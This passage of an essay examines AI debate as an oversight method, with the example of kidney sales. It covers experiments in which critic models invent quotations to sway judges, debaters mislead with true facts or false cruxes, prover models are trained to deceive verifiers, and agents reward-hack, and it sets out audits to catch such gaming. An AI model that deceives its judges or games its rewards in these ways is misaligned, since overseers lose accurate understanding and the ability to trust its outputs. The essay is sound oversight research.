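DeepMind's experiments with a critic suggest that false accusations would be a real problem. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting it to short answers, the critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. It also added bold type and capital letters. In early trials with no limit on the length of critiques, even the ordinary judge sided with the critic on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but the researchers think that a critic trained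 in debate will hack the judge unless something restrains it.

They can tolerate some of this because they intend to keep only the solver's first answer. In their post, they compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney and accept that it may lie as long as the solver ends up correct and aligned. A developer who only wanted a model that writes clear first answers could reason the same way. But if a debate is meant to help the judge understand the kidney question, the judge also learns from the critic's speeches, and a false accusation damages that understanding even if A's first speech was excellent.

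### Does the judge believe the objection?

On factual questions, an opponent seems to protect human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical, to judge claims about the disease. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides in 448 sessions, and a single copy argued for a randomly chosen side in another 448. In both setups, GPT-4o had reference sources to cite.

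Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in the debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. Debate most clearly protected people with mainstream views, who switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. That is encouraging for the judge whose sound view A tries to blur. For sceptical judges, debate's advantage over a single adviser was smaller and could have been due to chance.

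*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found a similar pattern on less familiar subjects. Its ten topics were little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the human judges began with a false general belief about their topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but did not improve with a single adviser. Guessing would have given 50% accuracy. Although one debater argued for the truth in every debate, more than four in ten judges still got the answer wrong.

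AI judges varied much more. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debates to 8.1% afterwards, even though a debater argued for the truth. This variation matters for a clarification reward because training takes so many debates that the judge will usually have to be a model.

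Elasky and colleagues offer one explanation for failures like these. In their reviews of transcripts with correct verdicts, the judge gpt-oss-20B had worked through the answer itself 67–82% of the time without a critic, but only 16–31% of the time with one. It summarised the critic's opinion as testimony instead of checking it. A judge like this would treat true and false accusations in much the same way.

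Persuading a judge can also be harder than finding the truth. The DeepMind team used an answer key to train the critic, once to say whether a solution was right and once to convince the judge of the right verdict. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge.

More judges might help, depending on who they are. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* also describes panels of seven AI judges who discussed each debate before giving a final answer. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. On panels that mixed models and personas, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. When human judges' separate votes were combined, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% after them. A developer who wants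 several judges to weigh an accusation should therefore choose different models, or keep the judges from talking to each other.

An accusation is easier to believe if the judge can check it. If B says that A used "exploit" in two senses, the judge can reread the speech. But if B says that the judge's view doesn't rest on transplants, the judge can consult only its own impression, which A has just influenced. If B complains about A's framing, the judge may agree and still be swayed by it, just as instructions to reflect did not reduce framing effects in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study.

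### Does exposure cost enough?

A expects a total reward of 0.52 if it oversells the transplant question and the exaggeration stands, 0.11 if B exposes the exaggeration, and 0.18 if it names the real crux instead. Overselling therefore gives A a higher expected reward unless B exposes it at least 83% of the time. That rate is hard to reach because B has to notice the exaggeration, point it out and convince the judge. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, B exposes the exaggeration only 73% of the time.

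A large enough penalty for exposed gaming would cancel the remaining gain from it. If opponents succeed in exposing gaming 73% of the time, a penalty of 0.06 is enough. If they succeed 20% of the time, the penalty would have to be about 1.3, and it would also fall on every honest debater whom the judge wrongly found guilty.

Under some measures, A gains from gaming the reward even if B exposes it. With KL divergence, A's blurring speech earns 0.737 bits before B can reply. If B then exposes the trick and brings the judge back to 0.90, B earns 0.531 bits. Even if the developer subtracts each debater's reward from the other's, A still ends with a net reward of 0.206 bits.

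Exposure also takes time, which a debater can exploit. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), Kovařík and Carey analyse a simplified game called feature debate. The world is an endless list of facts, and each debater reveals one per round. The judge updates correctly on each fact but ignores that the debaters may have chosen it strategically, and stops after a fixed number of facts. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and the rewards depend on whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate.

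Kovařík and Carey do not let debaters lie in their game. They reason that lying won't benefit a debater if the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can then test and punish it, which assumes most of the four premises. Even so, debaters can mislead this judge with true statements. In one construction, one fact reveals an unlikely problem and a second, equally unlikely fact reveals a fix. When a dishonest debater mentions the problem, the judge's estimate drops to zero, and the honest debater has to use a turn to point out the fix. In a harsher version, answering a single objection takes several turns.

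Suppose each side in the kidney debate has five speeches, and B has three misleading objections that each take one speech to raise and two to answer. A would need six speeches to answer them all, so the debate ends with an objection unanswered. Kovařík and Carey prove that the true answer wins if it depends on no more facts than each debater has turns, because an honest debater can then reveal them all. If it depends on even one more fact, the judge can end up as wrong as possible.

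Length limits kept DeepMind's critic from overwhelming the judge, but the team acknowledge that such limits also leave a critic less room to explain subtle errors. A debater can expose a blurred word in two sentences, but would need much longer to explain why five conditions that look independent must actually be all true or all false together.

In another construction, every new fact surprises the judge, who swings from near-certainty in one answer to near-certainty in the other. If the debaters receive opposing rewards for the verdict, this mainly benefits whoever speaks last. If they share a reward based on KL divergence, it would benefit both greatly, since each swing between 0.95 and 0.05 adds 3.8 bits to the reward.

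Kovařík and Carey treat a large advantage from speaking last as a warning sign. If reversing the order of speakers greatly changes the debaters' rewards, the debate is probably far from favouring the truth. Suppose the judge ends at 0.70 when A speaks last and at 0.40 when B does. If both play as well as possible, the model implies that optimal answers can miss the truth by at least half the gap, or 0.15. Developers can measure this gap without an answer key, so they can look for it on moral questions too. A small gap is less informative, since a judge with a fixed prejudice may give the same verdict in either order.

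### From known answers to moral questions

All of these experiments used questions with right answers, and none rewarded debaters for clarity. The DeepMind team warn that results may differ for value judgments, because a judge with no objective truth to refer to may find it much harder to tell flattering or merely plausible arguments from sound ones. They suggest that future experiments on such questions could use a stronger model, kept out of training, in place of known answers. This would help detect tricks that fool only weak judges, though the stronger model's answers would reflect its own moral leanings.

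The encouraging results probably apply best to gaming the judge can verify from the transcript. A shift in the meaning of "exploit", a repeated condition or a badly combined set of probabilities is much like an error in a mathematical proof, and the judge can recognise it without knowing whether kidney sales are right. A false crux or a slanted summary has no close equivalent in these experiments. The discouraging results are easier to extend, because a judge that stops checking answers to programming problems once a critic has spoken is unlikely to be more careful with claims about dignity.

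The results may also depend on how far the judge lags behind the debaters. DeepMind's judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself, and the team say that a much larger gap might bring different kinds of failure. Elasky and colleagues found that debate still helped across a wider gap, with a judge that solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself, compared with 62.5% for its debater. How well humans could supervise far more capable systems is part of a wider dispute, which Irving debated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI safety, at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. According to gustaf's record of the debate, *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky expected that aligning superhuman AI is beyond the reach of current human institutions, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. The part of that dispute most relevant to an opposing debater is whether developers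 can begin with models that aren't already inclined to collude. If they can't, opposing rewards may not prevent collusion, because two debaters with a common aim could give up reward to protect that aim.

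## Tests for whether a clarification was real

An opponent can expose gaming only if it notices the problem and the judge believes the opponent. A developer can also test the judge directly after the debate.

A clarification is real if the debate leaves the judge better able to:

1. answer new questions about the issue, such as whether debt relief for sellers would change the verdict
2. state each side's case in words that the side accepts
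3. reach the same verdict when the wording of the question changes but the facts do not.

Checking these abilities doesn't require knowing the right verdict, and a judge who stays at 0.50 can have all of them. Any one of them alone is weak evidence of a real clarification. A prejudiced judge gives the same verdict under any wording, and a judge with a good memory can recite both cases without being able to apply either. The judge must also have improved, because one who could already do all this has gained nothing.

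### Removing the contribution

To find out what A's speeches added, the developer can show one copy of the judge the whole debate and another copy the debate without A's speeches, then give both the same new cases. With human judges, the developer would compare two groups of people.

The result depends on how many of A's speeches the developer removes. Suppose the judge can correctly sort eight of ten cases as exploitation or not before the debate, five after A blurs the word "exploitation", and eight again after A separates its senses. Without A's last speech, the judge would sort only five correctly, so that speech seems to have helped with three cases. Without any of A's speeches, the judge would still sort eight correctly, so A added nothing. Removing all of A's speeches therefore detects confusion that A created and then cleared up, as well as empty speeches that get credit for what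 the judge worked out alone.

If the developer compares the judge's credences instead of its answers to new cases, the test gives credit for anything that changes the judge's mind, including a false crux. Debater A could also make its speeches hard to remove by introducing a technical term that B then has to use, so that the rest of the debate makes little sense without them.

*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison as a training reward. Its AI agent asks users about incomplete requests. After each reply, the method compares the probability of the agent's next action given that reply with its probability if the reply had been "No information found". The larger the difference, the larger the reward for the question. The agent is also rewarded for completing the task.

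Kong and colleagues prove that the agent needs a minimum amount of information to succeed. For example, it needs at least 3 bits to be sure which of eight equally likely goals a user has. But information doesn't guarantee success, since a reply can change what the agent does next without helping with the task. Kong and colleagues therefore checked whether the agent was earning the reward with broad questions such as "Could you tell me more?" Among the 10% of turns with the highest information rewards, 58.8% asked for a specific missing detail and only 12.4% asked a broad question.

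This good result depended on a rule that gives information less weight when some attempts at a task turn out better than others. With a fixed weight, the shares were 32.3% and 31.2%, and broad questions earned more on average than specific ones. Without the reward for completing the task, one model's average score fell from 0.481 to 0.319, slightly below its score of 0.326 before training. A debate about kidney sales has no completed task to reward, so its debaters would also be trained without this reward.

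### Changing the judge or the wording

One test is to show the transcript to a fresh judge, because some tricks work only on one judge. If A has learned that the original judge trusts anything described as a "key distinction", a fresh judge may find that the distinction clarifies nothing. A fresh judge also brings no confusion from earlier debates.

An honest debate could still fail this test, because free refusal may be the first judge's crux but not the fresh judge's. The developer should instead ask the fresh judge to predict how the first judge will vote on new cases. A debater trained against this test would drop the tricks that work on only one judge and keep those that work on most, such as switching the meaning of a word.

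Asking copies of the judge the same question in several agreed wordings catches slanted framing, but it doesn't reveal options that nobody thought of. It also misses false cruxes, because a judge can be wrong about its own view no matter how the question is worded.

A debater could adapt by making the judge stubborn, for instance by urging it to settle on an answer and ignore new descriptions. The developer can detect this by changing the facts as well as the wording. If the judge's verdict depends on whether the sellers are free to refuse, it should stay the same when "sale" becomes "paid donation", but it may need to change when the sellers gain other ways to pay their debts.

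### Accepting the crux in advance

Before the evidence arrives, the developer can ask both debaters and the judge to accept the same if-then statement about the crux, as people do when they look for a double crux, and to agree on what evidence would settle it. The debaters should do this before they know their sides. Otherwise, a debater that expected to lose on the judge's real crux would reject it.

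Requiring the debaters to agree on a crux makes it harder for one of them to name a crux just because it suits their side, or to change it once the evidence is in. But debaters under pressure to agree may choose something vague or impossible to resolve, since that hurts neither side. Their agreement also doesn't show that the judge's decision depends on that crux.

The developer therefore has to check the crux against the judge's behaviour. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models a person deciding whether to accept an AI system's claim by making a series of small checks. A check is evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the AI answers. Questions that only ask for clarification can guide later checks but are not evidence. If a conference schedule has to meet 20 requirements and breaks at least one, checking a requirement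 at random has at least a 1 in 20 chance of exposing the problem.

Their model leaves out statements without a definite truth value, which may include "the law should allow kidney sales". But "this judge's votes depend on the number of transplants" is a claim about the judge that someone can check. If the claim gives the wrong prediction in 40% of possible cases, the chance that it fits ten randomly chosen cases is only 0.6%. More checks also reject more true claims, as Zhang and colleagues point out. If the judge makes a mistake in 5% of cases, a true claim passes all ten checks only 60% of the time. A debater could adapt by making a weaker claim, such as "the number of transplants is one important factor", which no single case can refute.

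### Planted questions and trained deceivers

A developer can also hold debates where it already knows the right crux. For example, it could instruct a model to judge kidney markets solely by whether sellers can refuse, and hide this instruction from the debaters. These tests can catch false cruxes, missing parts and repeated conditions, but they can't show whether a debater behaves differently on real questions.

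Training would favour such a debater if it could tell planted debates from ordinary ones. In the earlier example, A gained 0.34 more by overselling the transplant question than by naming the real crux. If 5% of debates are planted and A never recognises them, a penalty of about 6.8 for each false crux in a planted debate would cancel that gain. If A recognises nine in ten planted debates and is honest in those, the penalty would have to be about 65.

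Prover-verifier games go further by training a model to mislead. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) had a large model, the prover, play two roles on grade-school maths problems. It earned a reward for convincing a smaller model, the verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and wrong solutions in the sneaky role. They then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process.

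Over the rounds, the sneaky prover took longer to find ways to fool the verifier, and its mistakes became subtler. People working under a time limit got better at judging helpful solutions and worse at judging sneaky ones, although the evidence on sneaky solutions comes from a pilot study with design flaws. If the finding on sneaky solutions is right, explanations that fool one judge can also fool others, so a fresh judge offers less protection than it seems to.

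The helpful prover's solutions were clearer, but it solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be right. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoided this drop in accuracy by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions. In their experiment, which used smaller models, the rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver's own and 22.3% for a version of the older method. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

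Both experiments used known answers to train the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to be less relevant where such answers are too hard to obtain, though they suggest that clarity learned on other subjects might carry over. For moral debates, questions with a planted crux could replace known answers. A developer could train one debater to name the planted crux and another to name a convincing wrong one. Nobody has shown that a judge trained this way would be better at spotting a false crux on a real moral question.

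### An audit of the kidney debate

If the judge is a language model, the developer can test copies of it without disturbing the debate. For example, the developer could write 200 short cases about kidney markets that differ in details such as the sellers' debts, the price and the number of transplants. The judge writes a paragraph about what its verdict depends on, then votes on every case. Another model is given the cases and this paragraph, but not the votes, and predicts how the judge voted. The better the judge understands its own view, the more accurate these predictions should be.

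The judge also summarises each side's case five times, and fresh copies of the debaters say whether they accept the summaries. Finally, the developer asks for the judge's credence under three agreed wordings. The table compares the results before the debate with those after two possible debates:

| Measure | Before the debate | After A oversells transplants | After A names free refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
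| Clarity rating, from 0 to 10 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Votes predicted correctly, out of 200 | 130 | 114 | 170 |
| Summaries accepted, out of 10 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Gap between highest and lowest credence | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

If A were rewarded by how much the clarity rating rose, it would earn 4 points for overselling and 3 for being honest. But overselling makes the judge slightly worse at explaining its own votes.

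The developer now looks more closely at the debate in which A oversold transplants:

- **Removal.** Without A's speeches, the judge's paragraph predicts 128 votes, so the speeches didn't help.
- **Fresh judges.** Three other models read the transcript and find it clear, but they can't predict the first judge's votes any better than before.
- **Wording.** A passes this test. The judge is waiting for the transplant figures, so its credence stays near 0.50 however the developer puts the question.
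- **Crux.** The judge expects transplant figures to move it to 0.80 or 0.20, but copies that didn't hear the debate move only to 0.60 or 0.40.

In the last result, A changed how the judge describes its view without changing the view itself. The judge's votes on the 200 cases still mostly follow whether sellers can refuse. The result would be innocent if A had taught the judge that transplants matter more than it had thought, but then the votes should have started to follow the number of transplants.

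This shows that the clarification failed, but A may have made an honest mistake. The developer therefore runs 100 planted debates. A names the wrong crux in 45 of them, and 38 of those favor its side, far more than the half expected from honest mistakes. The developer concludes that training has taught A to choose convenient cruxes and withholds the reward.

A debater trained on the audit would find ways around it. Debater A could persuade the judge to adopt a crude rule, such as always choosing whatever saves the most lives. The judge's paragraph might then predict 195 of the judge's 200 votes. Comparing those votes with the votes of copies of the judge that didn't hear the debate would reveal the change, but penalizing such changes would also discourage A from making arguments that ought to change the judge's mind.

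### Paying for clarity only when the answer is right

On questions with known answers, developers can reward a good explanation only if the answer is right. This can be necessary because an AI may earn more reward while getting fewer answers right. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes an AI search agent that earned separate rewards for right answers and for good habits, such as basing its answers on the passages it had found. During training, the total reward rose to about 0.50 while the share of exactly right answers on test questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

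Verma's solution was to multiply the reward for good habits by a factor that depends on how closely the answer matches the right one, from 0 to 1:

factor = match ÷ (1 + e^(−match))

The factor is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for a half match and 0.73 for a perfect one. Verma reports that the gaming then stopped, though this is one developer's account of one project.

*LongTraceRL* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a more controlled comparison. It rewarded a model for mentioning the people, places and things that a sound chain of reasoning should pass through. The model averaged 53.3 on five benchmarks before training, 59.0 after training in which only right answers could earn this reward, and 57.1 after training in which any answer could. When any answer could earn it, the model collected more total reward but got fewer training questions right.

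*SAIL-RL* (2025) uses a similar rule. It multiplies scores for the decision to reason, the quality of the reasoning and the answer, so a zero for any one makes the product zero. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists another example, a method for programming tasks that rewards reasoning only if the code works.

A debater could still get the right answer and then game the other parts of the reward. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), a model trained for both correctness and variety learned to answer correctly and then add irrelevant text, which made its responses look more varied. When the researchers gave more credit for variety in responses that resembled the question, the model added text that was only superficially related to it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewards for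 final answers also encourage models to guess and check instead of working the answer out.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a conditional reward that gave the helpful prover credit for convincing solutions only if they were correct. This version trained less well than their main one. They suspect that helpful and sneaky solutions developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to check the mathematics.

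None of these rules works directly on the kidney question, because nobody can say whether the judge's verdict is right. Using the verdict as the condition would reward A for clarity only when A wins. The developer could instead multiply the reward by the share of the possible improvement that the audit finds. Naming free refusal raised the number of predicted votes from 130 to 170, which is 57% of the possible improvement, so A would keep 0.22 of its 0.390 bits. A would earn nothing for overselling transplants. But because the audit would then be part of the reward, A would again gain by teaching the judge a crude rule.

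### Committing to a rule in advance

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies how a judge can benefit from announcing the rule for winning before the debaters choose their arguments. In the paper's example, a politician asks two economists for historical evidence about raising the minimum wage. One economist could cite 32 cases and the other 8, but the politician has time to check four from each. Both can supply four, so the number they submit doesn't show who has more.

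The politician can solve this with a rule that has nothing to do with economics. Before the debate, the politician ranks every possible set of four examples at random and promises to side with whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The first economist can choose from 35,960 sets and the second from 70, so the second wins about 0.2% of the time. If each economist submitted a single example instead, the second would win 20% of the time.

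Heckett and Conitzer prove general limits on the error of such rules. They also prove that deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete, which suggests that the decision could take impractically long for large debates. Their low error rates depend on the better side having many more arguments and on the judge being able to verify them.

Moral debates may meet neither condition. Debater A might have thousands of facts about the benefits of kidney sales, while B has a single decisive objection to treating the body as merchandise. B could also create more options just by rewording that objection. A random ranking would favour the side with more points, even if each point mattered little.

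Announcing a rule but leaving part of it to chance could still improve the audit. A developer can publish the method in advance and draw the 200 cases at random after the debate. A would then know how the test works but couldn't prepare the judge for particular cases.

### Measuring clarity without rewarding it

A developer could also use clarity only to inform the judge, and base the debaters' training reward entirely on the verdict. After the debate, the developer would tell the judge that its account predicted only 114 of its 200 votes, and the judge could look for a better crux before deciding.

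This removes the direct incentive to game the measure, but an indirect one remains. If a good clarity report makes the judge more likely to side with A, training A to win also trains it to produce good reports. The developer can avoid this by asking the judge for two verdicts, one before seeing the report and one after. Only the first affects training, and the second is for actual use.

The drawback is that debaters again have little reason to find a crux that leaves the credence unchanged, or to concede a good point. The developer could train several debaters to win and keep the one that does best on the audit. Choosing among a few finished debaters puts much less pressure on the tests than thousands of training updates, but it can only select for clarity that training to win happened to produce.
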